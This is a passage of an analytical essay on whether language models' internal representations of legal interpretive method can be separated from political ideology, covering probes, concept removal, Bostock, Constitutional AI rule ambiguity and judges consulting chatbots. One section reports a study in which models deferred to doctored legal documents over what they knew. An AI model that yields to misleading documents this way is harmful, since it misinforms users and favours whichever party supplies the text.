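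The models' distance from Scalia does not show that they are purposivists. In ten cases where text and purpose always point to opposite results, and the text favours the liberal side in five, a consistent textualist would cast five liberal votes and five conservative ones, and so would a consistent purposivist. Both would probably land near the middle of the scale, although they would disagree about every case. The models also gave no reasons, so their answers contain no other evidence of method.

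A scale with a second dimension might better separate method from ideology. Researchers studying the justices' votes have found one that runs from legalism to pragmatism and cuts across ideology. But that dimension would still describe patterns in votes, and a researcher would have to check whether the models' reasoning matched it.

The single scale can still help test the rival explanation. If steering towards textualism moved a model steadily towards Scalia across a politically mixed set of cases, the vector would probably include political ideology. The model should be measured in the role of a judge, because the same models give different results in other roles. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked them to answer a survey as voters, all of them fell on the Democratic side, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

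Researchers can also compare models before and after instruction tuning. On the voter survey, three base models were mostly near the political centre, while their instruction-tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) similarly compares the internals of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B along Tam's partisan direction. Researchers could measure how much the same pairs of models rely on text and on purpose. If tuning changed a model's politics a lot but didn't change its balance between text and purpose, it would be harder to regard political ideology and interpretive method as one property.

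### Textualists on both sides

The clearest legal example of interpretive method diverging from politics is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Three employers had fired workers for being gay or transgender, and the Court ruled six to three that they had broken a 1964 law against discrimination "because of" sex.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote the majority opinion, and the four liberal justices and Roberts joined it. Gorsuch assumed that "sex" meant biological sex in 1964. He argued that an employer acts "because of" sex whenever changing the employee's sex would have changed the decision. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, therefore acts because of sex. Because Gorsuch found the words unambiguous, he gave no weight to how few people in 1964 would have expected this result.

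The dissenters also relied on the text. Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, asked what the words had conveyed to reasonable people in 1964, and compared the majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag. Brett Kavanaugh argued in a separate dissent that the ordinary meaning of a phrase can be narrower than the literal meaning of its words. For example, "cold war" does not mean any war fought in winter, and a ban on vehicles in a park does not cover a baby stroller. OnLabor's *Commentary Round Up Bostock v Clayton County* quotes the legal scholar William Eskridge, who described a debate among "three different textualist approaches".

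In *Bostock*, a probe that detects the political result should separate Gorsuch's opinion from the two dissents, whereas a probe that detects method should classify all three as textualist. However, a probe that detects the author's politics would also score them alike, because Republican presidents appointed all three authors. *Bostock* can therefore rule out the political result as an explanation, but not the author's politics. Ruling out both requires textualist opinions by liberal judges.

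There are now quite a few of these. Re, in *Legal Realignment*, argues that political and methodological commitments are separate dimensions with no intrinsic link, and gives an example of a justice for each combination:

| | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint (roughly formalism) | Scalia | Kagan |
| Discretion (roughly functionalism) | Alito | Breyer |

Functionalism here means giving judges room to adapt the law to circumstances. Re treats text versus purpose as one instance of constraint versus discretion, so the rows are only an approximate guide to textualism.

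According to Re, a movement that controls the courts has reasons to want discretion, while its opponents want rules that constrain judges. When control of the courts changes, the wish to appear consistent slows each side's switch. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), Scalia wrote an emphatically textualist dissent for three justices against a majority opinion by Roberts. Kagan did the same seven years later in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Re also argues that the *Bostock* dissents echo *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, an 1892 decision famous for putting a statute's spirit above its letter, which makes it less certain that the dissents should simply be labeled "textualist".

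Because of this realignment, a researcher could test whether a probe had learned method or politics by training it on opinions from the years when textualism was mainly a conservative cause and testing it on recent ones. A probe that had learned politics should mislabel Kagan's textualist dissents and perhaps count some of Alito's purposive arguments as textualist, while one that had learned method should label both correctly. The researcher would first have to edit out stock phrases.

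### Does textualism push judges to the right?

Even where party and method are related, the relationship is inconsistent. *The Paradoxical Impact of Scalia's Campaign Against Legislative History* examined more than 240,000 federal appellate opinions from 1965 to 2011. Republican appointees were less likely than Democratic ones to cite floor debates and committee hearings, as expected after Scalia's attacks on such material, but more likely to cite committee reports. A researcher who labelled opinions by their use of legislative history could therefore find a link with party in either direction, depending on which documents they counted.

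Brudney and Baum (2026), in *Does Textualism Constrain Supreme Court Justices?*, tested whether textualist tools keep justices from following their political preferences. They found virtually no constraining effect in more than 660 labour and employment decisions between 1969 and 2024. According to Anita Krishnakumar's review in Jotwell, since 1986, under Chief Justices Rehnquist and Roberts, both liberal and conservative justices reached results that matched their ideology more often when their opinions used ordinary meaning than when they did not.

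This is bad news for the claim that textualism restrains judges, but moderately good news for anyone trying to separate method from politics. If relying on ordinary meaning simply pulled justices towards conservative results, liberals who relied on it should have reached liberal results less often. They reached them more often. (Under Chief Justice Burger, from 1969 to 1986, the pattern for liberals was the opposite.)

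The evidence is limited because justices choose their own arguments. A justice may appeal to ordinary meaning mainly when it supports the result they prefer. That would produce the same figures even if textualism strongly constrained anyone who applied it in every case. Researchers can randomly assign interpretive methods to a model, which they cannot do with justices.

The date of these decisions is another confound. Between the 1969–1976 and 2014–2023 terms, the share of majority opinions that mentioned dictionary definitions rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, while the share that mentioned purpose fell from 84.5% to 45.8%. The Court also became more conservative over the same period. A probe trained on all these years could learn to distinguish old opinions from new ones, and its output would correlate with both method and politics.

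### Removing the ideology direction

A proper test would start with equal numbers of textualist and purposivist opinions from the same period, each group split evenly between liberal and conservative results. The judges' politics would need balancing too, which is difficult with real opinions. Newly written opinions on obscure statutes would make this easier, and would also prevent the model from relying on recognisable authors or memorised commentary.

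Choosing cases by subject can reduce the overlap between method and ideology before any balancing. Ash, Chen and Lu (2019), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, found that the language of federal appellate opinions was generally only slightly partisan, with civil rights and First Amendment cases as the notable exceptions. Citations were significantly partisan, so removing them would be sensible.

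The next step is to find the ideology direction and delete it. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest deletion is

h′ = h − (h·r)r

which makes every activation's reading along r zero. The choice of r matters a great deal. Tam's probe had an AUC of about 0.94, but the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations had an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer, so the two directions cannot be the same. Deleting the probe's direction would leave part of the difference between the averages in place, and a newly trained probe could use it to recover party.

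In Tam's deletion experiment, removing the partisan component made the model's description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild it. Researchers should therefore train new political probes after each deletion, including at later layers, and keep deleting until those probes do no better than chance on new cases. The political labels should come from legal opinions as well as from tweets or lawmakers' names.

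They would then train a new probe for method. If the probe still separates textualist from purposivist opinions, and a classifier that uses only the opinions' words does not, politics is no longer a plausible explanation for the probe's success. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much accuracy falls regardless of which directions are deleted.

Steering needs a separate check, in which the researchers would remove the political component from the method vector and repeat the paired-case test described earlier, with the text favouring the liberal side in one case and the conservative side in the other. Steering with the remaining vector should also leave the model's statements about immigration and abortion unchanged, since Kim and colleagues found those topics especially sensitive to political steering.

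No one appears to have run this test. The nearest result is from LePhilBench, where judges' profiles remained useful without their political score, though the other scores may have made up for its removal.

### Could the two be inseparable?

A sceptic could reply that interpretive method does not exist separately from ideology, so this test cannot isolate it. Models are trained on text from a legal culture in which conservatives promoted textualism for decades. If judges often use method to serve political ends, as Brudney and Baum's results might suggest, then distrust of regulators or of judicial creativity may be part of what "textualist" means in practice, and removing ideology would also remove part of the method.

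Deleting the conservatism direction from a model's activations can also remove much of the textualism direction, so a method probe might then fail even though the model represents method well. Suppose conservatism adds p = (1, 0) to an activation and textualism adds m = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. Deleting the component along p turns m into (0, 0.8), which is 80% of its original length. With a cosine of 0.98, only about 20% would remain.

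Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, offer a partial remedy. Their technique, called SPLICE, removes everything that a linear classifier could use to predict an unwanted concept, while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a label that the researcher wants to keep. It does this by projecting at a slant instead of at a right angle. In the example, the rule

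(x, y) → (0.75y, y)

sends p to zero and leaves m exactly as it was.

The slanted projection amplifies some noise when the method direction m is close to the political direction. If only a fifth of m lies outside the political direction, restoring m to full length also multiplies some of the noise by about five. If the two directions coincide, no projection can remove one and keep the other.

Balancing is also still necessary with SPLICE. If most of the textualist opinions are conservative, the covariance between activations and the textualist label already includes political content, and SPLICE will preserve it. On benchmarks about gender and occupation, Holsteg and colleagues removed the protected attribute with little damage to the main task. Whether legal method would survive the removal of political ideology as well depends on how closely the directions for the two align in a given model,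 which nobody has measured.

The Court's history gives some reason to expect a model's representations of interpretive method and political ideology to differ. A model that did not distinguish textualism from conservatism would have trouble predicting the next sentence of Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA*, and its training text probably contains many such opinions. But it might represent conservative textualism and liberal textualism separately, with no direction common to both. Computing the difference in means separately for liberal and conservative results, as suggested earlier for wins and losses, would show whether it does.

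If interpretive method remained readable and steerable in a model after the deletion, the sceptic would be wrong about that model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because it could result from a real overlap between method and politics or from an imprecise deletion that removed too much.

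## Consistency and neutrality in model-written legal analysis

Advocates of using models in legal interpretation often promise more consistent and more neutral results than judges produce. "Consistent" and "neutral" can each refer to several properties, and a model can have one of these without the others.

### What the promises could mean

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer when a question is reworded in a way that makes no legal difference. Consistency of method means interpreting the law the same way in different cases. A model that puts the enacted words above the purpose in a prosecution over fish should do the same in a dispute over expert fees. The method an analysis states should also be the one that produced its conclusion. But in the no-shoes experiments, the models' written reasons seldom mentioned a rule's purpose even though the purpose affected their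 answers.

A model that always ruled for the government would pass every rewording test without having any interpretive method. A model could also apply textualism faithfully and still answer two versions of a question differently because it misread a double negative in one of them.

Neutrality between parties means that legally irrelevant facts about them don't change the result. Posner and Saran found that a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which is evidence of such neutrality.

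A good way to test a model's political neutrality is to change the politics of a case while keeping the legal question the same. For example, a model could apply the same permit ordinance to a march for abortion rights and a march against them. This is a better test than checking for equal numbers of liberal and conservative results, which a neutral model might not produce because the law may favour one side in most of the cases that come up. Most models' votes in Supreme Court cases place them on the liberal side, as described earlier, but those votes don't show whether the models would fail this test.

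Neutrality between interpretive methods may be unattainable. Suppose a statute's text favours the government and its purpose favours the defendant. Any verdict will match the result of one method and not the other. A model could choose between the methods at random, which would be neutral over many cases but would give up consistency of method. It could give text and purpose equal weight, but that is itself a contested theory, which a strict textualist would reject. Or it could set out both analyses and decline to choose, which might make a useful memo for a judge but wouldn't decide the case. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that AI moves the difficult judgments in constitutional law around, and can make them implicit, but doesn't remove them.

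### One question in nine forms

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models answer consistently when the wording of a question changes. It gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, each in nine forms. Some forms reversed the order of the options, some asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and some added a "not". Earlier researchers had collected about 30 human answers to each scenario.

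In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model found that the insurance covered the loss on at least one form of the question and found the opposite on at least one other. This count exaggerates the problem for the strongest model. One form asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered, which is hard for people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. By contrast, a Llama model with one billion parameters split five to four in 129 of them.

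Even so, the inconsistency wasn't limited to the most awkward questions. Without the four forms that most often produced a minority answer, the models were still unanimous only 33% of the time. People answered only one form of each question, so the study can't show how much rewording would have affected them. Rewording might have had a noticeable effect, because a separate question about blame changed people's judgments about shoes.

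The study also compared the models' answers with the human ones. GPT-4 matched them best when given the plainest form of the question, where its probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the insurance applied. With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

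One of its misses concerned a sculptor who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, paint damaged the walls, and the sculptor claimed under a policy covering a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

GPT-4 and the Llama 3 models are now old, and the study excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The study would be easy to repeat, and anyone proposing a model for legal interpretation should probably repeat it on that model first.

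### When the documents are wrong

A model can also answer wrongly because it relies on the legal material in its prompt. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered without documents, with genuine documents, and with altered ones. The alterations changed details such as dates or exceptions so that the text suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to ignore material that seemed misleading.

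| | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the altered documents made the two larger models do worse than chance on questions they could often answer from memory.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less, but the evidence is thinner because it comes mostly from comparing different model families. Within families, Qwen-3 8B resisted slightly better than Qwen-3 4B (20.3% against 17.7%), and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same. Molfetta and colleagues also describe yielding to misleading authority as worst in law, but Gemini fell to 18.8% on medical questions with altered documents.

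The experiment tests deference to legislation rather than to judges, and it doesn't measure interpretive stance. A textualist given a doctored statute will reach the wrong answer by applying textualism correctly. The models failed to question the source. This matters for neutrality between parties, because a model that accepts documents without checking them favours whichever party supplies them.

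This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the compliance experiments described earlier, in which deleting or reversing a rule changed few verdicts. The models in those experiments could usually reach the right verdict without the rule, but common sense is much less help in determining which regulation repeals another.

### Nine models turn statutes into logic

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared interpretations of ten provisions of EU law by nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model turned the provisions into trees of yes-or-no conditions joined by operators such as AND and OR. A tree gives a verdict for every combination of facts, so software can search for every combination where two trees give different verdicts. Of 360 pairs of trees, 304 had enough conditions in common for a useful comparison, and about half of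 those gave different verdicts on at least one combination.

The most striking disagreement concerned the EU's AI Act, which prohibits some systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. Vernie and Grabmair's pipeline produced a scenario in which a company sells such a system to the police. The models split over an exception in the Act that mentions law enforcement. Four models' trees allowed the system because they treated any use in law enforcement as exempt. The other four prohibited it because they also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Commentators on the Act also disagree about the structure of this clause.

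This is a dispute about syntax, and both sides can claim to follow the text. The models also saw only the article, without the official guidelines or the Act's statement of its aims, so they had little evidence of its purpose beyond the wording. Two models could therefore share an interpretive method and still decide the case differently.

Other disagreements were simply mistakes. EU consumer law can treat a contract term as unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually. Let D mean that the supplier drafted the term in advance, and F that the supplier can't prove there was a negotiation. The models encoded the condition in two ways:

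Kimi K2.5: not negotiated = D AND F

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1: not negotiated = D OR F

In the test scenario, a gym manager improvised a clause during a sign-up meeting and later couldn't prove that the customer had negotiated it. D is false and F is true, so only the version with OR, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct, counts the clause as not negotiated. But a reader who saw only the verdict couldn't tell Kimi's wrong operator from a different view of the law.

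Agreement between models doesn't prove they are correct either. Kimi and GLM-5.1 shared another error in the same provision, which comparing them could not reveal. Each model produced only one tree per provision, so it is unclear how much two attempts by the same model would differ.

### Measuring disagreement over written rules

Companies that train models on written principles face a version of the same problem. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges responses against a list of principles, and those judgments help train another model. If the principles can be read in several ways, the training depends on which reading the judging model applies.

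He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happens. They rewrote principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as 56 rules and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For each conversation s, they calculated the entropy of the judgments,

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

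where P(y) is the share of judges that gave answer y. If all five judges agree, D is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for a few rules this happened in more than 85%. Under one of those few, a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

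Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and the response is checked against a rule about equality. Under a literal reading, any recipe that doesn't mention equality breaks the rule, even though the rule's purpose has nothing to do with soup. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI doesn't explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation, which may cause much of the measured disagreement.

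Their experiment with rewriting rules supports that explanation. A single model judged each conversation under 12 different interpretive instructions, and D here measured the disagreement among those 12 judgments. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty had an average D of 0.265, which fell to 0.027 when the wording was changed to "must not promote or condone". The soup recipe arguably breaks the original rule but plainly satisfies the revised one. Most of the seven people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty to oppose something is more demanding than a duty not to promote it. The revision made the judgments more consistent partly by settling what the rule required.

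The other remedy was to leave the rule unchanged and tell all five models how to read it. The same 12 instructions, which He and colleagues call interpretive constraints, include a "narrow" reading modelled on textualism, a "broad" one modelled on purposivism, and ten based on canons of construction. They tested these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without an instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring humanity's benefit.

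Some of this improvement may come from how the researchers selected the five rules. They picked the ones with the most disagreement when the prompt had no instruction, so almost any change to the prompt might have reduced it. An irrelevant instruction of similar length would have made a useful comparison.

Restricting the available interpretive strategies can increase entropy (D), although He and colleagues state that it can't. If nine of ten strategies lead to "complies" and one to "violates", D is 0.47. If only one strategy of each kind remains, D rises to 1. Restriction guarantees agreement only if it leaves a single strategy that every model applies in the same way.

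He and colleagues tested which way models lean when they receive no instruction on how to read a rule. They took the conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions led a model to opposite judgments, then checked which judgment matched the model's uninstructed answer. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, although most leaned towards narrow readings on some rules. Models given no interpretive method therefore still favoured one, and which one they favoured depended on the model and the rule.

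This finding does not make the models purposivists. A broad reading extends a rule to more situations, and purposivism only sometimes does this. In *Yates*, Kagan's textualist reading of "tangible object" was the broad one, and Ginsburg used purpose to narrow the term. The finding is therefore compatible with the experiments about shoes and dogs, in which models gave greater weight to text.

### Judges ask chatbots about words

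The dispute over using models in court has centred on a narrower task, finding the ordinary meaning of a word. *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, describes how Judge Kevin Newsom, a textualist on a federal appeals court, began experimenting with models in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor whose insurance covered "landscaping" wanted it to pay for a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means, then asked whether installing such a trampoline counts. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both said yes. The court decided the case on other grounds, and Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion.

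A few months later, *United States v. Deleon* raised the question of whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The answers varied in detail but consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. He took this agreement as a sign that the models had something to contribute, though he never proposed letting them decide cases.

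Advocates of the practice argue that models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing and so reflect common usage better than a judge's intuition or a dictionary. They also see models as more objective. Judges can pick whichever dictionary has a convenient definition and rarely explain their choice, whereas a judge who consults a model can publish the question and the full answer. Models are also far cheaper than surveys.

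Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that advocates have not shown that the method gives stable results, or that it measures meaning even when its results are stable. To illustrate the second point, they imagine a rigorous survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. The answers could be perfectly repeatable and still not be reliable evidence of the temperature.

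A similar doubt applies to a calculation by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose work influenced Newsom. They asked a model which of two divorce petitions a prenuptial agreement referred to, and it gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. These are probabilities for the model's next word, and treating 94.72% as the probability that the agreement means the second petition requires further evidence.

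Newsom's 30 queries repeated one question, so they show how much a model's answers vary at random but not how much they depend on the wording. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) says that extremely subtle, possibly unintentional changes to a judge's prompt can produce opposite results. Publishing the query is therefore a weak safeguard unless the judge also publishes any other queries that gave less welcome answers.

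Despite this instability, a model's answers can measure something real, as surveys of people can even though their results vary from one sample to the next. The size of the variation matters, and so does whether the average answer matches what people mean. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy therefore goes too far when it argues that if the same question gets different answers over time, the answers must be matters of opinion and not empirical facts.

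Better models and better testing could answer many of these objections, but others would remain even if a model predicted ordinary usage perfectly. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that applying a legal term always involves value judgments, and that crowdsourcing its meaning lacks democratic legitimacy. In a passage the Berkman Klein Center quotes, they object that the method replaces the judge's own determination of what the law is with people's aggregated judgments, or a model's prediction of them.

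That objection is strongest against a judge who treats the model's answer as decisive. Newsom proposed using it as one piece of evidence, which leaves the decision with the judge. A textualist could reply that the legislature enacted words for the public to read, so evidence of how the public reads them serves democracy. But if Pruss and Allen are right, much of their argument also counts against judges who rely on surveys.

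In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose. "Landscaping" might mean making land look attractive, maintaining plants, or altering the terrain in general. A model that confidently answers that the trampoline counts as landscaping hides the choice between these meanings and presents a value judgment as a fact about English.

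Courts also have to settle on one meaning, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise, but a judge ordinarily considers the rival readings and gives reasons that the losing party can attack on appeal. A model could list the rival readings too, if the judge asked for them. Waldon and colleagues similarly recommend that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal term means, but could use them to look for arguments the judges have overlooked.

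Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise He and colleagues for treating disagreement between models mainly as inconsistency to remove. They argue that disagreement often shows that a rule has several defensible readings, and that agreement might be more troubling because it would create an illusion of consensus. This is a good point about a word like "fairness", but it is less convincing as an explanation of disagreement in 85% of ordinary conversations, many of which probably resemble the soup recipe. Entropy alone can't distinguish disagreement that reflects a real moral choice from disagreement that reflects bad drafting. In either case, the practical response may be to send the rule back to the people responsible for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that works this way, in which a model applies several paraphrases of a policy and refers a case to human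 policymakers when the verdicts differ.

### What a stance direction could add

These studies all judge models by their outputs. A direction in a model's activations could help in ways that output tests can't easily match if it passed the tests described earlier, meaning that it tracked the model's adopted stance and that steering along it changed the model's reasoning.

The direction could help explain why a rewording changed an answer. If the measured stance stayed the same while the answer flipped, the model probably misread the question. If the stance also shifted, the new wording may have changed the model's interpretive method.

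It could also reveal whether a model changes its method to suit a result. Let s be the reading along the direction while the model analyses a statute, with higher values for textualism. An auditor would collect cases in which text and purpose conflict and calculate

Δ = mean(s, text favours the government) − mean(s, text favours the defendant)

A model that applies one method consistently, whether textualist or purposivist, should have a Δ near zero. If s instead averages 1.2 when the text favours the government and −0.8 when it favours the defendant, Δ is 2.0, and the model is relying on text mainly when text helps the government. The auditor would need to match the two groups of cases on how clear the statutes are, since any reasonable reader gives more weight to clear words.

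Flagging single cases is harder. Suppose a model departs from its usual method in 5% of its analyses, and a probe flags 90% of these but also 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 analyses, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false. A judge could use such a probe to choose which analyses to check, but a flag alone would not be enough reason to reject one.

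A direction could also reveal a model's default method. He and colleagues had to run each case under three prompts to find a model's leaning, whereas a probe could read it from a single run, even if the model's written analysis included no stated method or a misleading one. But a reading of zero would not mean the model is neutral, because the zero point depends on the opinions in the probe's training set. If those include extreme textualists and mild purposivists, the midpoint between them will lie on the textualist side of what most lawyers would call balanced. A probe can show that one model is more textualist than another, or that a model has changed, but it can't establish what a neutral model would look like.

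The most ambitious use would be to hold the interpretive method fixed by steering every analysis to the same measured value. Steering vectors often fail on individual prompts, as described earlier, so each case would need checking. Even perfect steering would not resolve many disagreements, because two textualist interpretations of the AI Act's exception would still conflict. It might also make the analysis worse, since competent textualists consult context more in some cases than in others, and steering to a constant value could suppress that judgment.

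### A steady method can still be unfair

A model that applies one interpretive method consistently can still favour one side. Suppose text and purpose conflict in 100 prosecutions under broadly drafted criminal statutes, and the text favours the government in 80 of them. A consistent textualist model would rule for the government 80 times and a consistent purposivist model 20 times. Both would be neutral between the parties in the sense that no irrelevant fact about a defendant affected the result. But the two models would disagree in every case, so the choice of model would determine all 100 outcomes.

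Individual judges' methods have similar effects, but judges differ, and a defendant can appeal to a court with different members. If many courts used the same model with the same setting, they would repeat its errors, and those errors would be harder to notice because fewer decisions would conflict.

A steering vector would also be harder to contest than a written instruction. A defendant's lawyer can read "follow the ordinary meaning of the words" and argue that it is the wrong approach, or that the model didn't follow it. The lawyer could do little with a list of several thousand numbers and a strength of 1.5, even if the court disclosed them. The vector might contain political ideology or a tendency to affirm, which only an expert with access to the model could detect. A sensible arrangement would be to state the method in a written instruction and use the vector only to check whether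 the model followed it.

For now, a court would struggle to do either internal check. Newsom queried commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. A provider could report a stance reading alongside each answer, but the court and the parties would have to trust the provider's probe. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models for legal interpretation, and a court that ran one on its own computers could let each side's experts examine the activations. The court would also have to keep using the same version, because a direction found in one set of weights may not work in the next and researchers would have to validate it again after every update.
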